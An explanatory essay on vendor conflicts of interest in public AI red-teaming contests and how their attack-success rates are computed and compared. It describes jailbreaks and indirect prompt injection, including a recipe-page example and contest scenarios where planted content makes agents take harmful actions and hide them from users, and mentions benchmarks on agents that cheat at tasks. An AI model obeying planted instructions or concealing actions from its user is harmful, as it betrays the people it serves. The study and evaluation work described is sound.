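# Vendor participation in public AI safety challenges and the integrity of their results

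## Public AI safety challenges and the firms that sell guardrails

A public AI safety challenge is an open event in which outsiders try to make AI systems fail, or submit defences against such attempts, under published rules and usually for prizes. The targets are mostly large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and AI agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as reading a mailbox, running code or placing an order. Security specialists call this work red teaming, meaning attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. The results are usually figures showing how often attacks succeeded or which model resisted them best.

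Vendors, meaning firms that sell AI models, the filters that protect models, or testing, take part in most of the large challenges. They pay prizes, supply the systems under attack, write scenarios and enter teams, and in several cases a vendor runs the whole event.

### Guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A guardrail is a filter, classifier or additional training meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or obeying an attacker. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and harmful. A developer can build a guardrail into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Other guardrails screen the model's input or check its output. *ACEA* (2026) describes software for matching attackers against defenders, in which a defender can block or rewrite the incoming message, filter the reply, or do both.

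Commercial systems often stack several of these. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) lists some of the defences that contestants had to get past. One marks outside text so that the model can tell data from instructions, another is a classifier that looks for malicious prompts, and a third uses a language model as a judge.

Every guardrail also blocks some harmless requests. The share of harmless requests it blocks is its false positive rate. A low number of successful attacks means little without that rate, because a filter that refuses everything stops every attack.

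Attackers get past guardrails in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to break its own rules. For example, a pupil might talk a school's homework helper into writing an essay when it has been told to give hints and never write the essay. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads, turning the system against its own user. For example, a recipe page might contain a hidden line telling AI systems to recommend one brand of flour. When a user asks an assistant to summarise the page, the summary recommends that flour, and the user may never notice the manipulation.

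Usage varies a little. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, calls attacks like the recipe-page example "indirect" prompt injection. It uses "direct" prompt injection for orders typed straight to the model, a category that overlaps with jailbreaking.

### How a challenge runs

Gray Swan, an AI security startup in Pittsburgh, ran a contest in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The contest is a useful example because Gray Swan published detailed rules for it.

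The organisers begin by writing scenarios. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists the kinds of misbehaviour that counted, including leaking confidential data, prioritising an illegal goal over the assigned task, and making unauthorised transactions. New target behaviours appeared in four waves so that latecomers still had a chance.

The organisers then enrol the systems. In 2025, contestants faced several models under false names, and anyone who tried to identify them risked disqualification. What a firm enrols can matter a good deal. According to the organisers' report on a 2023 contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model wrapped in extra safety layers. Differences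 in results between two such entries would partly reflect those added layers.

Gray Swan's rules required participants to write every attempted attack without automated tools and to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the challenge ended.

Every challenge needs someone to decide which attacks count as successful, usually called "breaks". In the 2025 contest, a panel of AI judges gave instant verdicts, and contestants could appeal to human experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart, who also calibrated the AI judges. Other organisers keep more discretion. Under the participation agreement for the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* run by GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, the organisers may remove judges and change the judging criteria at any time without notice.

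Software can also do the judging, by checking whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, but the same attacks can yield different counts depending on how a break is defined. In the human contest behind *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on published defences, an attack scored only if the agent also finished the job its user had given it. The main paper dropped that condition and counted success on the attacker's task alone, as in its automated attacks. The paper disclosed the change, and there was nothing improper about it.

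Prizes affect what contestants look for. Gray Swan's $171,800 prize pool included $86,000 for the contestants with the most breaks, $45,000 divided by number of breaks, and $25,800 for being first to break a given model on every behaviour in a wave. Only $10,000 went to people who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused. The ten best contestants also got a fast track to job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI.

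Public challenges produce a ranking, a paper or a dataset, and sometimes all three. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 24 models by breaks per attempt in a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. The rates range from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Vendor staff often co-write the papers. For example, staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes co-wrote a paper on a large prompt-injection contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

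### Three formats

Most challenges are attack-only, meaning that outsiders attack systems the organiser has picked. The success rates then depend heavily on how hard the organiser made the tasks. For example, in September 2025 HackerOne, which connects companies with freelance security researchers, ran a ten-day contest with the training company Hack The Box. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports 504 registrants, of whom 217 were active. About 98% of the active players finished the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one.

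In an attack-and-defence contest, outsiders build the guardrails as well as attack them. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one such contest, held at an academic conference on secure machine learning, in which each defence had to keep a language model from revealing a secret string. Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the protected model still answered ordinary questions. Attackers could first practise freely against each defence with random secrets. The organisers then fixed the secret, limited the number of tries and kept score. The best defence was the one that the fewest attackers broke.

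Amazon runs a commercial AI safety challenge. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, in which the company chose and funded ten university teams, five to build safe coding assistants and five to build automated attackers. For the second round, from December 2025 to October 2026, Amazon offered each team $250,000 and the winners a further $700,000 in prizes. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* explains that the teams worked with Amazon's own service for building custom models.

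In the remaining format, a firm invites people to break its own product. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did this twice with a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. In the first trial, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic counted only a "universal" jailbreak, one that drew detailed answers to all ten, and nobody found one. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

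A public demonstration with eight levels followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams earned a total of $55,000, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

In July 2026, OpenAI turned its public bounty for jailbreaks on biological risks into an ongoing private programme (OpenAI, 2026). It doubled the top reward to $50,000 and requires entrants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

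### From DEF CON 2023 to October 2026

In August 2023, three non-commercial groups (AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence) held the first large public contest at DEF CON in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as the model suppliers. Another vendor, Scale AI, built the testing platform. The 2,244 participants made 2,702 submissions and found the chatbots rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into falsehoods, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, wrote for the White House that the organisers would give the companies the data and hoped to open it later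 to approved researchers. The final report had authors from Cohere and Google as well as Humane Intelligence, and all partners received it for review before publication, though it describes its analysis as independent.

Contests then multiplied as security firms and governments began running their own. Gray Swan held its first in September and October 2024, with 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) gives the results of a contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, started a series in late 2024 that tests models in Asian languages. The 2026 edition tested whether apps leak data. It drew over 80 participants from 14 countries, and Google and the national programme AI Singapore were supporting model developers. IMDA's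 *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed more than an hour to extract data from an app in English but almost no time in Khmer. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, on indirect prompt injection. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up the $300,000 in prizes. By December, Gray Swan counted 19 challenges, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes.

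### Four terms for reading a result

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated total, which may be attempts, scenarios or test items. The same results can look very different depending on which total is used. In the 2024 academic contest, attackers extracted the secret in 5,461 of 137,063 chats, or 4%, but they broke all 44 defences at least once.

A static test runs the same fixed list of attacks against every product. It is easy to repeat and makes products easy to compare, but it becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to separate better models from worse ones.

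An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues stress the importance of such attacks because some defences seemed robust against simple attacks but failed against teams that had guessed how those defences worked. Human contests are valuable largely because people adapt without being told to.

The items in a held-out test are secret from the makers of the products it measures. Gray Swan, for example, does not publish its benchmark items, to keep them out of the data developers use to train new models.

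### What vendors stand to gain

A developer of AI models wants attacks to have a low success rate, and more than its reputation can be at stake. In 2026 one jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic brought the models back in July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Developers also gain from a bad result if they learn from it. Gray Swan tells contestants that their attacks directly help the labs secure their models.

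Firms that sell AI protection also benefit commercially when other companies' systems fail. At DEF CON in 2023, a researcher from the AI security firm HiddenLayer said that "there are no good guardrails", in an Associated Press story that Fortune carried. He may well have been right, but the published remark also served his employer's interests. In CrowdStrike's $100,000 contest in August and September 2026, players manipulated the AI agents of a fictional criminal organisation. CrowdStrike's announcement (2026) quotes its chief marketing officer, calls the company the leader in AI security and links to its product for detecting attacks on AI.

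Firms that sell testing need contestants to find vulnerabilities, because a contest that finds none is a poor advertisement for their testers. HackerOne now publicizes Anthropic's February 2025 challenge as a "Customer Success Story". Gray Swan has the most complicated position, because it ranks models, works for the firms that make them, and sells protection against the attacks that its contests reveal. It offers its contest platform to AI labs as a paid service, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* promises them vulnerabilities that their internal teams cannot find. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of the platform. The company also sells its own guardrail, Cygnal.

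None of this shows that any particular number is wrong. Challenges would lose a lot by excluding vendors, who control access to the most widely used models and pay much of the prize money. The question is when a vendor's involvement makes a published result less trustworthy, and what can fix that.

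## Conflicts of interest when a vendor organises, pays for or enters a challenge

Medical researchers faced this conflict of interest long before AI researchers did, because drug companies often pay for studies of their own drugs. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, did much of the clearest thinking about it.

### What a conflict of interest is

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that people reasonably believe create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest.

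The primary interest is the purpose of the activity. In medicine this might be the welfare of patients or the quality of research. In an AI safety challenge it is an accurate account of how well the systems resist attack, so that customers can choose between them and developers can repair them. The secondary interest is usually money, though Thompson also counts career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Such interests are objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Thompson does not think money corrupts people more than ambition or friendship does, but rules concentrate on it because it is easier to measure and regulate.

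The US Institute of Medicine adopted almost the same definition in a 2009 report. The relevant chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, draws on earlier work by Thompson, including *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), so the two are not independent authorities. The legal scholar Marc Rodwin has criticised their approach, and points out in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that the term has long had a clear, agreed meaning in law and public policy.

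Thompson and the Institute both hold that a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. The National Academies add that identifying a conflict is a judgement about the situation, not the person in it.

A conflict of interest is different from bias, fraud or incompetence. Suppose a woman agrees to judge the cakes at a village show, and her son has entered one. She has a conflict of interest from that moment, even if she marks every cake fairly. If her marks favour her son's cake, the result is biased, though she may not realise it. If she secretly alters another judge's score sheet, that is fraud. If she adds up the marks wrongly, that is incompetence, and the mistake may well hurt her son. Bias and incompetence also occur in contests where no judge has a stake.

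Thompson answers two replies that people with a conflict of interest often give, that money would never sway them and that critics should look at the quality of their work. Outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives, which may be unclear even to that person, and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. Most people who rely on the work cannot assess its quality, and experts may manage to do so only after the damage has happened. The same is true of AI challenges. For example, a hospital choosing an AI assistant cannot rerun a quarter of a million attacks to check a ranking.

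Thompson grades the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely the secondary interest is to sway a decision and by how much harm would follow. Influence is more likely when the sum is large relative to the institution's budget, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has a lot of discretion. Thompson considers a conflict involving a lab technician less severe than one involving the scientist in charge. The harm is greater when the consequences spread widely and when nobody independent reviews the decision.

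### The roles a vendor can hold

A vendor can take part in a challenge in at least seven ways, and each gives it a different kind of control.

| Role | What the vendor controls | How that can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant | Which version of its product attackers face, and with which filters | A specially protected version looks safer than the one customers get |
| Baseline supplier | The product or setting that serves as the comparison | A weak comparison product makes the others look strong |
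| Scenario author | The tasks and the forbidden actions | The tasks may resemble ones the firm has already trained its model to handle |
| Judge | What counts as a break | A strict definition lowers success rates, and may lower some more than others |
| Host | Rules, settings, timing and the written report | Many small choices can favour clients, or favour findings that create demand for the host's services |
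| Sponsor | The prize money and what it rewards | Prizes steer contestants towards particular models or attacks, and the sponsor can decline to pay next time |
| Recipient of attack data | Early knowledge of attacks that worked | The firm can repair its product before the next round while its rivals cannot |

A vendor's discretion varies widely with its role. A sponsor that pays into a prize pool but has no say in the rules has little control over the ranking, while scenario authors and judges make dozens of decisions that readers never see. The first trial of Anthropic's filters, which counted only universal jailbreaks, shows how much one of those decisions can matter.

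Combining roles increases the risk. A firm that writes scenarios and also enters a model has seen part of the exam paper.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March 2026 Gray Swan published the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

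Attackers planted prompt injections in material such as emails, files or web pages that an agent read partway through a task. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without mentioning it in its reply to the user. The contest tested 13 models. The attack success rate (ASR), counted per attempt, ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

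The paper includes a statement of who contributed what. The table combines it with the list of authors and the list of models.

| Organisation | Contribution | Its models in the contest | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Hosted the contest, built the benchmark, wrote the report | None | 9 |
| Anthropic | Proposed the contest, advised on its design and on the paper | Three Claude 4.5 models | 3 |
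| Meta | Helped develop scenarios and environments, advised on running its own model, commented on the paper | SecAlign-70B, which Meta had hardened against prompt injection | 11 |
| OpenAI | Commented on the paper | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 3 |
| UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | Commented on scoring, scenarios and the paper | None | 5 |

Seventeen of the 31 authors worked for companies whose models were in the contest, and the company that proposed the contest made the model that came first. These are conflicts of interest under Thompson's definition. Readers need to know about them, and Gray Swan deserves credit for disclosing them.

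The contribution statement in the paper by Dziemian and colleagues may be incomplete. It credits OpenAI only with comments on the paper and leaves out Amazon, which had two models in the contest. Elsewhere, they name OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as partners in designing the scenarios. They describe the sponsors as UK AISI and "frontier labs".

Author lists also omit some connections. The paper lists no author under both Gray Swan and a company with a model in the contest. However, OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Zico Kolter, a senior author listed under Gray Swan, was joining its board of directors, which gave him a role at both the host and a contestant. This is not evidence about how anyone scored an attack, and OpenAI's models did well but did not win.

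#### What the protections covered

The organisers gave the models random false names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, so the default model was effectively random too. This made it hard for participants to spare a favoured model or concentrate their attacks on a rival. Opus 4.5 still received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600, but the ASR adjusts for the number of attempts, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers.

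Giving the models false names does not prevent bias in the design of the contest, because the people who write scenarios can write tasks that suit one model without knowing which model is which.

Software judged the attacks in all 41 scenarios, four of which belonged to a pilot round and did not count. In 39 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In 34, including 32 of those 39, a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack passed if every score was above 7. Sponsors and entrants therefore did not decide individual verdicts, but people still had to choose the criteria and the threshold. Gray Swan based the threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

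The choice of criteria affected some models much more than others. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, the attack met the remaining criteria about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Opus 4.5. The published rates imply that Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in about 2%. If the contest had counted harmful actions alone, the gap between them would have been roughly eight to one instead of seventeen to one. Requiring concealment is reasonable because a user who sees no sign of an attack cannot undo it, but the rule made the winner's lead look about twice as large. Gemini would have looked far weaker than Opus 4.5 under either rule.

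UK AISI and CAISI, neither of which sells models or guardrails, provided some outside scrutiny. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the institute contributed to the methods of analysis and will receive data from the contest. According to Dziemian and colleagues, both institutes get the full set, so they could recalculate the ranking. Other readers cannot, because Gray Swan released its testing software but withheld most of the attacks to prevent misuse, publishing only 95 that had worked on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The institutes were also advisers, whom the host could overrule. Thompson's standard is that reviewers be "genuinely independent and effective", and the institutes' independence is clearer than their effectiveness.

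#### Whether the vendors' roles changed the ranking

Three of the host's settings could have helped or hurt particular vendors.

Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run around their models, so the results cover only the models without them. A developer that had put its effort into filters would have looked worse in the results than its product was in customers' normal use.

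Gray Swan also switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible, to be fair to models that lack it, but left it on in three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In later tests on Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. If reasoning also helps other models resist attacks, this setting disadvantaged Opus 4.5 and helped the model that came last.

The mix of scenarios also mattered. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that used ordinary software tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly on the computer-screen tasks, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues calculate that it would still have come last without those tasks, but by a much smaller margin.

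The other vendors' results are some evidence that influence over the contest did not secure a good ranking. Meta helped with the scenarios and supplied more than a third of the authors, yet its hardened model, SecAlign, did not do especially well. Gray Swan later collected up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, for a total of 217 against SecAlign and 44 against Opus 4.5. Amazon was also a scenario partner, and when Gray Swan reran all 2,679 attacks, 51% worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, compared with 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

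The more lasting worry is the commercial relationship between the host and the companies it ranks. A $40,000 prize pool is trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI, but Kahn reports that Gray Swan helps both companies and Google DeepMind test models before release. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers under non-disclosure agreements. Thompson considers a continuing relationship like this more serious than a one-time grant. However, Google DeepMind's model came last, which counts against any theory that Gray Swan protects its clients.

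Opus 4.5 was probably the hardest of these models to hijack. The exact ratios between models are less reliable because they depend on choices that interested parties helped to make.

### The argument for excluding vendors

A simple response would be to keep vendors out of challenges altogether. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A vendor with a stake in the result may distort it.
2. People who rely on the result cannot tell whether that has happened.
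3. Disclosing or managing the conflict does not remove the risk.
4. A challenge can do its job without vendors.

It follows that organisers should exclude them.

A vendor with a stake in a challenge may distort the result, but so may almost anyone else capable of running one. Academics want publications, charities want donors, and Thompson counts recognition and career advancement as secondary interests. Disqualifying everyone with a stake would leave few organisers, so the risk of distortion is a better argument for comparing stakes than for a general ban.

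Readers can detect only some of the distortion. They could use the Arena's published rates to estimate how the concealment rule affected the gap between two models. But no outsider can find out which scenarios the organisers considered and dropped, or why.

There is good support for the claim that disclosure is not enough. Thompson calls disclosure necessary but usually insufficient, because the people who learn of a conflict may not know what it means and may have no alternative. Disclosure can also make matters worse. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research in which advisers felt freer to give biased advice after disclosing a conflict. In other research, people receiving advice felt pressure to satisfy the interest the adviser had disclosed. Nobody has shown that readers of AI rankings react the same way, but a list of sponsors at the end of a paper probably does little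 to change how they read a bar chart.

Managing a conflict of interest goes further than disclosing it. In medicine, it can mean selling the shares in question, limiting someone to the part of the work that only they can do, or appointing an independent body to oversee the project. Thompson warns that management merely permits the conflict unless the independent oversight is sustained. The false names and automated judging in the Arena were ways of managing conflicts in this sense.

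The argument really turns on whether a challenge can work without vendors. Their defenders say that only vendors can provide access, money and repairs.

Anyone with an account can attack a model that is already on sale, although this may break the developer's terms of use. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or to switch off a company's filters as the Arena did. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that security worries make many developers hesitant to give evaluators deep access. It adds that evaluators also need privacy, because readers may otherwise find it hard to trust their independence. A company that grants access can set conditions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the independent evaluations that Anthropic allows will create meaningful oversight.

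The reply about money is the weakest of the three. A charity or a government could easily pay $40,000 in prizes. Replacing the four developers that put up $300,000 in October 2026 might be harder, especially if contests of that size became regular, but the sums are still small by the standards of research funding.

Only the developer can repair a closed model, so any challenge that aims to make such models safer has to involve the developer at some point. But developers can respond poorly to reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a jailbreak that drew instructions for a chemical weapon from its model, and received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Companies that do run reporting programmes grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have reason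 to understate it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to grade the reports, notify every affected company and coordinate publication after the repair. Developers would help design the grading standard and pay the rewards, but they would no longer grade reports about their own systems. This seems to me the right kind of solution, though getting rival companies to accept it may be difficult.

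The replies therefore fall short of a general defence of vendors. They show that developers must sometimes supply access and must always hear about the flaws, but not that developers need to write scenarios, set the scoring rules or help write the paper. Thompson discusses a similar case in medicine, where a researcher who holds the patent on a drug might not lead its trial but could still advise on the dose.

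Excluding too many people also does harm. Fung and Thompson warn that regulators can miss real conflicts, but can also ban harmless ones because they discount the damage a ban does. In their example, reported by Harvard's Ash Center, officials barred an economist from working on student loan policy because she, like tens of millions of other Americans, still owed money on a student loan.

A ban on model developers alone would also leave challenges to firms with a different stake in the results. CalypsoAI, a security company now owned by the technology firm F5, ranks models with its own commercial testing product. In July 2026 F5 Labs (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. A firm that sells AI security has a reason to make the average model look unsafe. It has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, so Claude's high score is mildly reassuring about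 the Arena.

### Rankings that model developers do not run

#### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a ranking in July 2026 that suggests how much an organiser can do without the developers' sponsorship. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards against requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, using the interfaces that paying customers use. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons.

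Among the random jailbreaks, 63 were universal against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the expert's jailbreaks raised the totals to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, but there were still none for the other two models. FAR.AI calculates from these results that finding one universal jailbreak with its tools costs $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost above $14,000 for the two stronger models, if such a jailbreak exists.

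FAR.AI calls the leaderboard independent, and its finances mostly support that. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its main funders for 2025, most of them philanthropic. One is the AI Safety Fund, supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. FAR.AI also earns money directly from developers. *Adam Gleave*, AI Frontiers' short biography of FAR.AI's chief executive, mentions that the organisation tests models for OpenAI before release, so FAR.AI, like Gray Swan, ranks a company it works for.

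FAR.AI, by contrast, limits its relationship with developers. Under the policy in *We are committed to transparency*, for-profit developers may provide at most 10% of its annual revenue. FAR.AI may sign non-disclosure agreements about unreleased models, but it promises never to accept one that restricts what it can say about public models. It may delay publication to prevent harm, but not to spare a company embarrassment. These rules address two of the factors in Thompson's test, how large the payment is relative to the budget and how much control comes with it.

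Vendors still had some influence on the method. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded whether each jailbreak had worked, including those against OpenAI's own models. Timm and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on 600 examples. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the totals are probably too low. That miss rate is unlikely to explain a difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none, but successes against OpenAI's models were too rare for the check to show whether the grader missed a larger share of them.

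FAR.AI also based its minimum standard on defences that leading developers already use. This is a sensible way to show that a standard is achievable, but it gives an advantage to the companies whose defences were used as the model, without anyone having a conflict of interest.

The leaderboard weakens the case that challenges need vendors, at least for ranking models already on sale. It serves the other purposes of a challenge less well. It used only fixed attacks and left out those that adapt to the target, partly because of their cost. FAR.AI also still had to send its full transcripts to the developers and hope they would act.

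#### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with one of the company's own. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the refusals count for more.

Vendors helped decide what the index should cover. It appeared alongside a classification of AI risks that Artificial Analysis developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations, including developers such as AI21 and Reflection and security firms such as CrowdStrike, HiddenLayer and Gray Swan. The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which the industry partners identified as their greatest concern. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where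 the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

This is a sensible place to start, because a test needs clear right answers. But choosing a test's subject is a form of scenario writing, and it can help a vendor without changing any scores. If a company's models are good at refusing to discuss explosives but bad at protecting private data, an index that covers only explosives will favour that company.

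One technical choice, however, works against NVIDIA, one of the two main partners. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs models with downloadable weights itself, without any safety filters. This puts downloadable models, including NVIDIA's, at a disadvantage.

To judge how independent the index is, a reader would need to know more than who the partners are, including how Artificial Analysis earns its money and whether any of the partners are its customers.

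#### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

The tracker collects Gray Swan's test results. By early December 2026 it held reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, covering dangers such as chemical misuse, biological misuse and agents that cheat at their tasks. On the chemical benchmark, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

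Gray Swan says that its own researchers write the benchmarks and that it publishes every result. Publishing everything is a useful safeguard because it stops the company from quietly dropping a client's bad score. The tracker also has an independence policy, a public log of changes and a way to report errors. The test items are private, so outsiders have to trust Gray Swan that they are fair.

The log entry for 2 December 2026 lists new prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Nemotron is NVIDIA's family of models and, judging by the label, Gray Swan had modified or protected this version. If so, Gray Swan wrote and ran the test and published the score for a system it had helped build. The same entry adds a credit to Meta, which also develops models, on the benchmark for cheating agents. The label and the credit at least let readers see these connections, but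 Gray Swan could remove most of the doubt about its own products by having someone else run the test.

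## What a challenge result measures

The contest that Gray Swan and UK AISI ran in March and April 2025 produced two headlines. One was that attackers succeeded against the best model in fewer than 1.5% of attempts, and the other was that success rates were close to 100%. Both figures are correct, but they are ratios of different quantities.

### One contest, several success rates

Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. They tried to produce 44 specified kinds of misbehaviour, such as a medical assistant revealing another patient's records, and succeeded about 62,000 times.

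Gray Swan (2025) ranked the models by total breaks divided by total chats. The arena stayed open after the contest ended, so the figures have changed slightly since. On Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons step by step before answering has the lowest rate, with 1,636 breaks in 112,513 chats (1.45%). Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the highest, with 5,000 breaks in 77,145 chats (6.48%).

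*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, uses other totals.

| Figure | What counts as a success | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard rate, best model | A break | All chats with that model | 1.45% |
| Average rate in the paper | A break | User sessions | 12.7% |
| Behaviour rate | A behaviour that attackers produced at least once | All target behaviours | 100% for every model |
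| Benchmark rate, one query | A behaviour that one selected attack produced | All target behaviours | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Benchmark rate, ten queries | A behaviour that at least one of ten selected attacks produced | All target behaviours | Nearly 100% for most models |

The leaderboard's rate across all 22 models is about 3.4%, so counting by session seems to make attackers look almost four times as successful. A session probably contains several chats, which would raise the rate, though the paper's averaging method may also contribute to the difference.

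The benchmark rates come from a second experiment. After the contest, the researchers used a stricter AI judge to select 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so high success rates were likely. The attacks' success against two models that had not been in the contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, is more informative.

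The rate per chat is more useful to a customer choosing between two models, because the behaviour rate was 100% for every model. The behaviour rate helps show whether a determined group of attackers will eventually succeed, but it depends heavily on how many people try. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning faced about 2,560 chats for each behaviour, and attackers elicited each behaviour 37 times on average. With that many attempts, it would have been surprising if nobody had managed to elicit one of the behaviours.

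### From one attempt to many

A little probability connects the low figure with the high one. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on another. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the best model, p is 0.0145:

- In 100 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.9855^100, or about 77%.
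- In 300 attempts, it is 1 − 0.9855^300, or about 99%.

An attacker would need 48 attempts for an even chance of breaking Claude and 11 for Llama. A single attempt is about four and a half times as likely to succeed against Llama, but over 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is 77% against Claude and 99.9% against Llama. For anyone facing persistent attackers, the gap between first and last place is therefore smaller than it looks in the ranking.

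Real attempts are not independent, and the departures from independence pull in different directions.

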